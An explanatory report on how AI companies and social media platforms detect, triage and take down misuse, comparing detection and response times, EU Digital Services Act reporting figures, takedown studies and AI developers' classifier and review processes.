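# How fast AI companies can act on reported misuse, and what limits them

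## What happens between a report of misuse and a takedown?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run AI models on their own computers. People use the models through chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude, or write software that sends requests through an API, a programming interface. Some people abuse the models by running scams with them, writing malware, or uploading sexual images of children. The company may detect the abuse with its own systems or learn of it from an outside report. It then has to decide whether to act and what to block, which may be a single web link or a customer's entire access. Any action that stops the misuse counts as a takedown.

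The deployer is the company that runs the model and gives others access to it, and often it also trained the model. An API customer is a person or firm that uses the model through the API. Many API customers build products for their own end users, whom the deployer may have no way to identify. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. Under that definition, a law firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT is a deployer, and OpenAI is a "provider".

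### The stages of a case

A case starts when the misuse does, but usually only the abuser knows about it until there is an alert. Some alerts come from classifiers, automated systems that score content or behaviour for a likely violation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that run at the same time during a conversation. A company that acts on such an alert is taking own-initiative action. Other alerts come from outside the company as notices, which are reports that specific content or conduct is illegal or breaks the rules. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page, for example, points users to a web form for illegal content. Public authorities can also issue binding orders, though according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company received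 none from EU member states that year.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online services handle illegal content, sets out what a company must do after it receives a notice. The law applies to online services generally, including parts of AI services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" at the end of August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the stricter duties that follow, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' news item *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Under the adopted text of the DSA from the Council of the EU, the company must confirm receipt of a notice "without undue delay" if the sender left contact details. It must then decide in a "timely" manner and tell the sender the outcome. The articles on notices don't set a deadline in hours.

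Under the DSA, a usable notice should also explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. This works for social media posts but rather poorly for AI misuse, because a private chatbot conversation has no address that an outsider could cite, and the victim of a scam email usually cannot tell which company's model wrote it, let alone which account. People may also struggle to use reporting channels where they exist. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did field research on ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it falls short of baseline expectations.

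The company first triages reports, ranking them by severity, credibility and urgency to decide who or what reviews them, and when. Triage methods vary between companies. A person or an automated system then reviews the evidence. OpenAI says in its DSA report for 2024 that it first checks content against its own terms. It assesses the content under the law only if the content complies with those terms and someone has alleged that it is illegal. Some reviews find no violation, and the company takes no action.

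Organised abuse goes through a longer process, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists as six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Attribute" means working out who is behind the activity, and "disrupt", the fourth step, means banning the accounts. Anthropic does not say whether a ban ever waits for attribution. If it does, the accounts may still work while investigators study them.

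The company can also act first and review afterwards. When OpenAI's classifiers flag an uploaded image or video as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI temporarily removes it, and a human moderator then reviews it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI makes the removal permanent and reports the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. The temporary removal is an interim restriction, a reversible limit that applies during the review. It prevents the harm from continuing while the moderator decides, which is the slow part of the process.

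Once the company decides to restrict a user, the DSA requires it to give that user a statement of reasons no later than the date the restriction takes effect. Online platforms must then accept complaints for at least six months. Appeals are also routine at AI companies. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

### Why "six hours" can be true

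In a hypothetical case, a fraudster starts using an account to write scam messages at hour 0. A bank reports the account to the AI company at hour 70, and the company suspends it at hour 76.

Detection time, here 70 hours, runs from the start of the misuse until the company's first alert. Response time, here 6 hours, runs from that alert until the company acts. The duration of misuse is their sum, 76 hours.

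In this case, a company could truthfully say it acted within six hours, and in the EU it would be following the reporting rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which contains the forms for DSA reports, requires companies to measure the time from receiving a notice to acting on it. They may leave out notices on which they decided not to act. For action taken on their own initiative, companies report the number and type of measures, but not how long they took. If a classifier, rather than the bank, had caught the fraudster at hour 70, the case would have added one to the count of measures but would not have been included in any reported time.

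The gap would be wider if a classifier had flagged the account at hour 20 but nobody read the alert until the bank wrote in. Detection time would then be 20 hours and response time 56 hours. The official figure would still be six hours, because it is measured from the notice.

Separating detection time from response time also shows where time could be saved. In the original version of the example, halving the response time would have prevented three hours of fraud, while halving the detection time would have prevented 35. These proportions are made up, and real cases could look quite different. Response time alone doesn't show whether detection or response takes longer in most of a company's cases.

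Published figures also compress many cases into one number, which on the EU forms is the median. Suppose a company closes 100 cases, of which sixty take one hour, thirty take six hours, and ten hard ones take 200 hours. The median, the middle time when the cases are ranked by speed, is one hour. The 95th percentile, the time within which the company closed 95 of the cases, is 200 hours. The median describes an ordinary case well, but it would stay at one hour even if the ten slowest cases took a year. The 95th percentile is more useful to anyone worried about the worst abuse, at least if serious cases take longer to investigate.

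The medians in OpenAI's 2025 filing depend on how the company rounds and combines times. OpenAI explains that "0 hours" means anything from one to 30 minutes, and that the figure for a broad category, such as the protection of minors, is the median of its subcategories' medians, with no weighting for how many reports each one received. For example, a category might have three subcategories: one with 900 notices and a median of 40 hours, one with ten notices and a median of two hours, and one with five notices and a median of one hour. The published figure for the category would be two hours, although the typical notice waited about 40.

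### How good the alarm is

Detection time depends heavily on the classifier. Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags.

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier flags 200 accounts, and 80 of those are abusive. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 40%, and its recall, the share of abusive accounts that it flags, is 80%. The other 120 flagged accounts are false positives. A reviewer has to check these legitimate accounts or, if the system acts automatically, they lose service. With a stricter threshold, the classifier might flag only 50 accounts, 45 of them abusive. Precision would rise to 90%, but recall would fall to 45%, and the number of abusive accounts missed would rise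 from 20 to 55.

Those 55 have no response time because there was no alert. Their detection time keeps running until someone sends a notice or a later request triggers the classifier. Comparing companies on response time alone can therefore be misleading. A company that flags only the most blatant cases and deals with each one within an hour could leave more abuse running than a slower competitor with a more sensitive classifier.

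Companies publish little that would show how many legitimate users their systems flag or how many abusers they miss. The DSA calls for indicators of accuracy, and for 2024 OpenAI reported a 42% improvement in its moderation classifier, measured by "area under precision recall curve". That measure is roughly the classifier's average precision over every level of recall it could run at. It is a reasonable way to compare an old classifier with a new one, but it does not reveal the threshold OpenAI actually uses, so nobody can work out either number from it.

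### What a deployer can take down

A takedown on a social network usually removes a post. An AI service can take down a wider range of things, and some of these takedowns block much more innocent use along with the abuse than others.

| Target | What stops | Limits and costs |
|---|---|---|
| A shared conversation | Other people can no longer open the link | Anyone who copied the text still has it |
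| A custom chatbot | Other people can no longer use it | Its maker may keep access |
| An account | One user's access | The user may open another account |
| An API key, the code that identifies a customer's software | Every request made with that key | The customer may hold other keys |
| An organisation's whole access | All its keys and every product built on them | Innocent end users lose the product too |
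| A feature, such as image upload | That use of the service, for everybody | Legitimate users lose the feature |
| A model | All use of it through the deployer | Every customer has to move to another model |

Companies can restrict access in degrees. OpenAI can keep a custom chatbot (a "GPT") off the front page of its store, remove it from the store, or close it to everyone except its maker. For accounts, OpenAI has an automated system that counts violations and sends warnings before it cuts anyone off. A deployer can also cap how many requests a customer may send, which slows an abuser down without requiring a final decision about the account.

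The official EU categories cover actions typical of platforms: removing, demoting or labelling content, suspending payments, and suspending or closing accounts. There is no separate category for revoking an API key or imposing a rate limit. Anthropic says in its own filing that the format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI records warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so its suspension figures include people who kept their access.

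The effect of a takedown also depends on the kind of misuse. A harmful post, shared conversation or custom chatbot does damage each time someone views or uses it, so removing it prevents further damage. An ordinary model answer reaches the person who asked within seconds or minutes. Once a fraudster has the letter or code, closing the account only prevents further requests. Stopping the single most dangerous answer therefore means acting before the model finishes writing it, and only an automated check can work that fast.

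### Models that nobody can switch off

All of this assumes that the model runs on the deployer's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model independently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring, limiting request rates, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating, and discontinuing the model as ways a host can respond to misuse. The developer can't do any of these with a downloaded copy.

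Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer cannot detect patterns of abuse in downloaded copies of its model or trace an incident to its source. Abuse can therefore go undetected indefinitely unless someone outside the company finds and reports it, and even then the developer has no account to suspend.

People who want to misuse an open-weight model still face some obstacles. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people download models, can delist one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The largest open-weight models also need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the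 risk at the frontier. But they note that a capable team can remove the safeguards and release the altered version for others to run.

If a developer offers a model both as a hosted service and as a download, it can ban an abuser from the service as fast as any other company could, but the abuser can move to a private copy or to another firm that hosts the same weights. The order of release therefore matters. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework with Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then opened access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have withdrawn the model.

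## How fast do online platforms act, and how much does speed matter?

Social media companies have to publish far more about their takedowns than AI developers do. Since September 2023, the EU has run the public DSA Transparency Database, in which platforms must file a record each time they restrict something a user posted. Each record includes the date the content was posted and the date the platform acted on it. The difference between the two dates is how long the platform took to act after the content was posted.

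Truong, Kim and colleagues did this subtraction for five platforms in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), using records from 2024. They kept only the records, about 513,000, in which the platform gave illegality as its reason for acting. This excludes most decisions, because platforms justify more than 99% of them by their own terms and conditions, even where the content may also break the law. They dropped X because its data had suspicious patterns, and LinkedIn and Pinterest because they had too few records of illegal content.

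### From posting to removal

The delays range from days to most of a year.

| Platform | Records | Mean delay (fitted) | Half removed after | Still up after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days | 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days | 90% |

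The mean delays come from Truong and colleagues, who fitted a curve to each platform's records. The last two columns are calculations from that curve, which has the formula

P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

Here P(t) is the share of items still online t days after posting, and τ is the mean delay. For TikTok, τ is 6 days, so the share still online after one day is exp(−1/6), or 85%. It falls to 37% after six days and 10% after two weeks. Half the items are gone after 4.2 days. The mean is higher because a minority of items stay up much longer.

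The formula assumes that an item's chance of removal is the same every day, about 15% on TikTok, however long it has been up. Truong and colleagues found that the formula fits reasonably well for short delays, but that more items stay up for a very long time than it predicts, so they regard their averages as optimistic.

A mixture of easy and hard cases would produce this pattern. Suppose half of a platform's items had a mean delay of one day and the other half eleven days. The overall mean would still be six days, but 3.3% of the items would remain up after a month, about five times as many as the simple formula predicts.

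The records mix categories with very different delays. On TikTok, the mean delay is one day for child endangerment, 8 days for terrorism and 54 days for fraud. On YouTube, it ranges from 12 days for hate speech to 2,362 days, about six and a half years, for privacy violations. People may often object to a video only years after its upload, in which case the privacy figure reflects late complaints more than slow review.

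The mixture also makes the ranking of platforms less clear than it looks. Copyright claims make up 92% of the YouTube records, so YouTube's 286-day figure mostly reflects copyright cases. YouTube's figure for hate speech is 12 days, close to TikTok's 10, but its figure for child endangerment is 88 days, compared with one day for TikTok.

All these averages cover only content that platforms eventually removed, because the database has no record of illegal content that they never removed.

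### What a delay costs on a social network

Researchers can't leave illegal posts online to watch them spread, so Truong and colleagues simulated a network. Their model has about 10,000 accounts, joined by 1.8 million follower links derived from real Twitter data. At each step, an account may post something new, reshare something from its feed, or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of posts are illegal. The simulated platform removes each illegal post with the same probability at every step, which reproduces the survival curve above. A removed post disappears from every feed at once.

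The team ran the model 70 times without removals and 70 times at each removal speed, with mean delays from two hours to 739 days. They then compared the share of illegal content in people's feeds (prevalence), the number of times users saw it (impressions), and the number of users who saw it at least once (reach).

In the model, removing illegal content with a mean delay below about nine hours cut its prevalence, impressions and reach by 95 to 100%. With a mean delay of one day, removal cut impressions and reach by only about 60%. It still reduced prevalence at somewhat longer delays, but had almost no effect at 46 days. TikTok's and Facebook's real delays fall between nine hours and 46 days. Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube take longer than 46 days, and removals at their speed had no significant effect on prevalence in the model.

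The nine-hour figure is an average time from posting to removal, not a deadline for acting on a notice. A platform with that average would still have 37% of its illegal posts up after nine hours and 5% after 27 hours.

The model is also heavily simplified. Illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones on average, all illegal posts are equally easy to detect, and users don't change their habits when the platform removes something. Truong and colleagues note that they may have underestimated the damage from delay if illegal content is more engaging in reality, or overestimated it if such content is less engaging. The results held up when the team varied the share of illegal posts, concentrated those posts in fewer accounts, or used an artificial network instead.

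A more serious limitation is that, in the model, posts spread only from an account to its followers. TikTok and YouTube, which supplied nearly all of the records, also show people a great deal of video from accounts they don't follow, so the model is probably a better guide to X or Instagram than to either of them.

Posts also draw responses at different speeds on different platforms. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) built an earlier model around a post's half-life, the time it takes to draw half of the direct responses it will ever get. They cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. An hour's delay in moderation therefore lets a post draw a much larger share of its responses on Twitter than on YouTube.

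Their second quantity, n\*, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly sets off, like the reproduction number of a disease. If n\* is below 1, the chain dies out, and one post leads to an average of 1/(1 − n\*) harmful posts in total, including itself. Removing every harmful post a fixed time after it appears lowers n\* because it prevents later responses.

Schneider and Rizoiu applied the model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam. In the typical case, n\* was 0.75 and the half-life was about seven and a half minutes. Without removals, one harmful post would lead to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts. They then tested removal after 24 hours, which they took to be the EU's requirement, although the DSA sets no such limit. By then, about 86% of the direct responses have already arrived, so n\* falls only to about 0.65. The total still falls to about 2.8 posts,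 which means that removal prevents 29% of the harm.

This works because a few responses keep arriving for a long time, and each response that removal prevents would have led to others. Removal therefore prevents less harm on less contagious topics. With the hashtag #americafirst, where n\* was typically 0.44, a 24-hour limit prevented only 13% of the harm, and preventing 20% would have required removal within 2.2 hours. The calculation assumes that harmful and harmless tweets on a topic spread in the same way.

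The two models' results for a one-day delay are quite different, 60% against 13 to 29%. Some of the gap comes from how they define the delay. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, one day is the average, so half the posts are gone within 17 hours, and removing a post also removes every reshared copy. In the half-life model, every post stays up for the full 24 hours, and each response has its own 24-hour period. One team also counts views, while the other counts new posts. Neither team observed real people seeing real illegal posts. Both models support the view that much of the damage on a fast network happens within the first day, but the nine-hour and 46-day figures come from a single simulated network.

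### Why the same platforms report hours

Facebook's mean delay of 31 days seems hard to reconcile with the figures published by its owner, Meta. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company took a median of 9.2 hours to act on notices from users in the first half of 2025. The median was 8.4 hours for notices from trusted flaggers, expert bodies whose reports platforms must prioritize under EU law, and 16.2 hours for orders from public authorities to act against content. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms reported medians under 24 hours for 2024.

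Meta measures its response time from when it receives a notice, while delays in the EU database are counted from when the content is posted. Truong and colleagues infer that a large part of the long delays comes before anyone detects or reports the content.

On the fitted curve, half of Facebook's illegal posts were still up after about 21 days, or 516 hours. Meta's 9.2 hours are less than 2% of that, so if both figures described the same posts, nearly all of the delay would have come before the notice. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the database also includes content that Meta found by itself, and the true split could be less extreme. But unless it were very different, earlier detection could still save more time than faster handling of notices.

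Meta's method of counting shortens its figure further, because it measures only the time to the first action on a notice. If a notice lists two posts and Meta acts on one within 24 hours and on the other after seven days, the company counts 24 hours. The 9.2-hour median also appears to cover only notices that led to action. Users sent Meta about 654,000 notices about Facebook content in those six months, and about 19% of them resulted in a removal or a block.

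Meta acted on a much higher share of notices from trusted flaggers, 317 of 401 (79%). But it left another 339 notices out of that count because a technical fault kept it from assigning them to Facebook or Instagram. None of those led to a removal.

### What outsiders found when they sent reports themselves

Outside testers can check such figures because they know when they sent each report and can see whether the content comes down. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, also posted the content themselves, so they knew when it went up.

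Researchers used AI to generate nude images of five women who do not exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the images resembled no real person. Ten new accounts on X posted each image once, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers then waited to see whether X would act on its own. It took no action for 10 to 12 days in one half of the experiment and 17 to 19 days in the other. X allows consensual adult content, so its systems had little basis for identifying these images as abusive until someone complained.

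The team reported 25 of the posts under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly. X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts that posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the posts reported for nudity and took no action against the accounts that posted them.

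In the copyright half, detection took about 18 days and the response took less than a day. The nudity reports still had no response after three weeks, and waiting longer might not have changed that.

Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to the law behind the copyright claims. But only the copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal statement, and in a trial run X asked for more information when the message was brief. Reviewers may find a more complete claim easier to decide. Audience size can't explain the gap, since posts in both groups had about eight views each. The experiment covered a single platform at one moment in 2024, but chance could not plausibly produce a split of 25 out of 25 against 0 out of 25.

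Copyright law works much less well away from the big platforms. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 54,000 real copyright notices about intimate images, sent between 2012 and 2024 and covering over 85 million web addresses. To measure removal times, Qiwei and colleagues tracked a smaller set of 1,564 notices with 70,502 addresses, checking each page repeatedly to see when it disappeared, according to the first version of the study.

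In the final version, the median page took more than 45 days to come down, and websites removed only 5.39% of pages within 48 hours. Google was quicker, dropping more than half of the addresses in non-commercial complaints from its search results within 48 hours. The pages were still online, but fewer people would have come across them. Most of the non-commercial complaints concerned smaller websites, and some hosts are outside the United States, where the law is very hard to enforce. X's one-day response to copyright claims is probably due partly to the law and partly to X having a working process for them.

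Results from tests with hate speech are harder to reconcile. digiQ, an organisation that monitors hate speech in Slovakia, sent notices to platforms as an ordinary user would. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them, according to *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, a summary published by INACH, a network of anti-hate groups. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, including incitement to violence and support for crimes against humanity. The summary doesn't give the number of notices, so it is impossible to tell how reliable the medians are.

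Some evidence suggests that TikTok didn't review those notices properly, though it may have done so and disagreed with digiQ about the law. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 83% of the appealed decisions in which TikTok had left hate speech up. People presumably appeal the worst decisions, so the error rate over all notices is likely to be lower. BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content* summarises a much smaller test with 21 reports by the Latvian think tank Providus, in which TikTok and Facebook replied with automated messages that they had found no violation. An automated rejection can arrive in minutes, and it lowers the median response time just as a careful removal would.

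The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers hate-speech notices that monitoring groups sent to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from early November to mid-December 2025. All five platforms kept their promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. Every platform except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, partly because some monitors had used the wrong reporting channel.

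There are now four figures for Facebook, and only some of them measure the same thing.

| Source | What the clock measures | Result for Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Posting to removal, 2024 | Mean of 31 days |
| Meta | Notice to first action, first half of 2025 | Median of 9.2 hours |
| INACH, on digiQ's test | Notice to assessment, 2025 | Median of 41 days |
| European Commission | Notice to review, late 2025 | Most within 24 hours |

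The 31 days and the 9.2 hours are compatible, for the reasons above. The 9.2 hours and the 41 days are much harder to reconcile, since both are measured from the notice. Meta's figure covers every kind of illegal content across the EU, including copyright claims, and probably only the notices that led to action. digiQ's figure covers hate speech reported by one monitor, and includes notices that Facebook eventually rejected. A platform that quickly removed obviously illegal content and took weeks to deal with the rest could produce both numbers.

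The Commission's result may be partly due to the companies behaving better than usual, since they had agreed to take part and knew the test was coming. In an earlier, separate test that digiQ ran in Slovakia, Facebook removed 6.1% of the reported content and Instagram removed 12.1%, according to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16*. Meta reviewed none of those notices within 24 hours.

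During the official exercise, INACH (2026) collected more than 2,000 cases from monitoring groups. When the groups reported as ordinary users, Facebook removed 60%, Instagram 39%, TikTok 62% and YouTube 27%. Differences in posts and languages could account for much of the large rise at Meta, because the groups worked in many countries and INACH's totals don't include digiQ's data. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse, also found a low rate at YouTube, which removed about a third of what HateAid reported in its own test between April 2024 and July 2025.

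Who sends a notice seems to matter a great deal. When digiQ used the special channels for expert organisations, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content. The Spanish Ministry of Inclusion, whose monitors follow racist messages on five networks, reported that platforms deleted 62% of the messages it notified in December 2025. Platforms removed only 14% in the first 24 hours, and 38% after the monitors reported them as a trusted flagger.

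The stated reason for a complaint may also matter. From August to December 2025, AKVAH, which documents antisemitism in Denmark, sent Facebook and TikTok 234 reports about antisemitic content. Both platforms removed more of the content it reported as illegal than of the content it reported as breaking their own rules. X's treatment of copyright claims fits the same pattern, with a much larger difference.

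### How far to trust the published figures

Every platform has to report its moderation to the EU both record by record in the database and as totals in a periodic report, and the two should agree. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked this in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* by comparing 630 million database records from eight platforms with the platforms' own totals for the second half of 2025, the first period under the EU's common reporting forms.

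For actions that followed notices from the public, Facebook's figures were fairly close, with 186,213 in the database and 155,213 in its report. YouTube's report had twice as many as the database. Snapchat had 1,755,538 in the database, nearly 600 times the 2,961 in its report. X reported 388,095 such actions but had no matching records in the database. The totals for actions platforms took on their own initiative matched no better. YouTube reported 30 million removals of user content under its own rules, while the database contained 170,000.

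In practically all of its database records, X also claimed to have acted on the day the content appeared and without any automation. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Taking the records at face value would have ranked X as the fastest platform in Europe, so Truong and colleagues were right to leave it out. Pinterest, which they also excluded, had a median of 372 days between the creation of content and the decision to restrict it.

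Some platforms also file their records late. The median record from X reached the database 31 days after the decision, and the median record from TikTok 18 days after. Late filing doesn't distort the takedown delays, because each record contains its own dates, but it can mislead anyone who downloads the data too soon.

Trujillo and colleagues gave the database records of Facebook and Instagram 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those of X 1.0. But X's periodic report scored 4.7, as high as any. The researchers suspect that separate teams produce X's database records and its report.

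*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined all 353 million records that the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days and already found a remarkable share of inconsistent data, with X's data the worst. The consultancy KPMG compared independent audits of companies under the DSA and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to notify people of decisions in good time.

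This doesn't show that the dates behind the 31 or 286 days are wrong, but nobody outside the companies can check them, because the database does not link its records to the actual posts. Even large errors would not erase the gap between TikTok's days and YouTube's months, but they could erase the gap between 12 and 10 days for hate speech. The medians in the companies' own reports are even harder to assess, since outsiders cannot see the individual cases behind them.

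Truong and colleagues want platforms to add to each record the time they detected the content or received a notice, alongside the times of posting and removal. Researchers could then measure how much of Facebook's 31 days had passed before Meta knew about the content, instead of inferring it from two sources that don't match.

### What applies to AI services

The gap between the two clocks does not depend on how content spreads, so it should exist at AI companies too. It may well be wider there, because outsiders can rarely see private chatbot conversations and more depends on the company's own detection. The X experiment suggests that detection can fail when abusive and permitted material look alike. AI companies face a similar difficulty with requests for help with a persuasive email, which a fraudster and a salesperson may word the same way.

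The findings about notices should also apply to AI companies, at least in outline, because they concern how companies organise their work. X dealt with one kind of complaint in a day and apparently had no working process for the other, though the pictures were the same. An AI company could just as easily respond quickly to some reporters and neglect everyone else. It could also match TikTok's half-hour median by rejecting most reports automatically, so a response time means little without the share of reports that led to action and some check on the rejections.

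The nine-hour and 46-day thresholds do not apply to AI accounts, because they depend on a post quickly reaching a limited audience, after which removing it prevents little further harm. A fraudster with an AI account keeps causing new harm for as long as the account works. If he sends 100 scam letters a day, suspending him on day 60 instead of day 90 prevents 3,000 letters, whereas cutting the mean delay from 90 days to 60 in the simulated network would achieve almost nothing. Cutting the delay from two days to nine hours prevents only about 160 letters, but in the network it turns a partial reduction in reach into an almost complete one.

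Real abuse won't be as steady as 100 letters a day, and someone who needs only one piece of malware may finish within the hour.

Shared conversations and custom chatbots are closer to social media. The audience for a link may peak and fade much as it does for a post, so it would make sense to measure a half-life there. AI-generated pictures and videos also spread this way, but mostly on other companies' platforms. Within minutes, the AI company can close the account that made a fake nude image, but the copies on X will stay up until X removes them.

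## How do AI developers find misuse and sort the reports they receive?

Outsiders rarely see what people do with a chatbot, so AI developers have to find much of the misuse themselves. They begin with automated scans, pass some of the results to employees, and send a few cases to specialist investigators or the police. A scan can take seconds, but a case takes longer when someone has to work out what a user meant.

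### Matching known images

The quickest cases involve images already confirmed as child sexual abuse material. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded image and compares it with a database of hashes of confirmed material. OpenAI does this for all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services, and Anthropic does it for images on its products.

Both companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, about 700 a day. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same months, about 83 a day, and also published how it found the material.

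| How Anthropic found the material | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 | 1% |
| Remainder that Anthropic does not explain | 254 | 2% |

OpenAI made more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, and a company that searches harder will also find more, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI has a worse problem or better detection. The totals also don't measure how long the companies took to report anything.

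Matching scales well because someone has already made the difficult decision that the original image shows abuse. Every later match reuses that decision with almost no extra work, no matter who uploads the image or why.

A new image has no hash in the database, and AI tools can generate new images endlessly, so companies use classifiers to detect them. A classifier's score is only an estimate, so a person has to check the image. OpenAI's moderators do this before the company reports an image. OpenAI doesn't say whether moderators also check matches with known images before it reports them.

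A better classifier shortens the queue of images that moderators must review. In November 2026, OpenAI released one it had built with the National Center and gave selected companies free access. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), partners who tried it early found as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags. If an older tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still catch the 300, raising the share of flagged images that are abusive from 30% to about 58%. Moderators would finish in about half the time, and the abusive images would wait less. But a person would still have to look at all 520, and the test doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

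### Reading conversations

Nobody can build an equivalent database for conversations, because abusers rarely write exactly the same thing twice and innocent people often write messages that closely resemble theirs. For example, a novelist and a future attacker might ask the same question about a past shooting.

Developers run classifiers on text as people write it. When OpenAI's tools detect a problem in ChatGPT, they typically warn the user or stop the model from replying, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. This can happen before the user receives anything harmful because no employee needs to be involved. According to the same page, OpenAI issues bans only in "a very limited set of circumstances".

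Companies often can't identify misuse from a single message, so they also track what an account does over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a message may look harmless by itself when the pattern across several conversations is worrying.

Microsoft describes how it looks for misuse among businesses that use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Classifiers assign a severity level to harmful prompts and answers. Other software then scores each customer on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, raise the score. A system like this usually needs several incidents to recognise a pattern, so it takes longer to detect someone who misuses the model only occasionally at first.

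By default, Microsoft then has another AI model check a sample of the flagged material. An employee may step in when that model's confidence is too low or the model isn't available. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. It typically lets them explain or fix the problem before it cuts off access, unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. This slows the response, but it's sensible when the abuser may be one of the customer's own end users. Customers with very confidential data can apply to be exempt from human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

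Google relies more on its employees, at least according to *Abuse monitoring*, its policy for the Gemini API. Automated systems scan for violations, and employees may review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Google may then contact the customer, limit or pause their access, or, as a last resort, close it permanently. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to monitor for abuse, so investigators can't use that log to read older ones.

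These descriptions leave different decisions to machines and people.

| Decision | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one ChatGPT reply | Decides | Nothing |
| Hide a new image that may show child abuse | Decides | Confirms or rejects the finding |
| Remove a custom chatbot from OpenAI's store | Can decide | Can also investigate reports |
| Ban a ChatGPT account | Counts violations and sends warnings | Usually reviews the violations behind the ban |
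| Confirm abuse by an Azure customer | Decides by default | Decides if the machine is unsure |
| Tell the police about a user | Flags the account | Decides |

Automated systems mostly take the steps that a company can easily undo. OpenAI automated more of these steps in the autumn of 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. ChatGPT now also suspends accounts for 24 hours when users ask for material that sexualises children, according to Technopolis News. Waiting for a reviewer could give an abuser several more days on the service, while a user suspended by mistake loses access for one day.

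Bans at Anthropic don't fit this pattern as well. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, which is far too many for employees to examine each one carefully. Software must have made, or nearly made, most of those decisions. Many of the bans may concern mass-produced accounts or people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The published total includes these along with bans for dangerous misuse.

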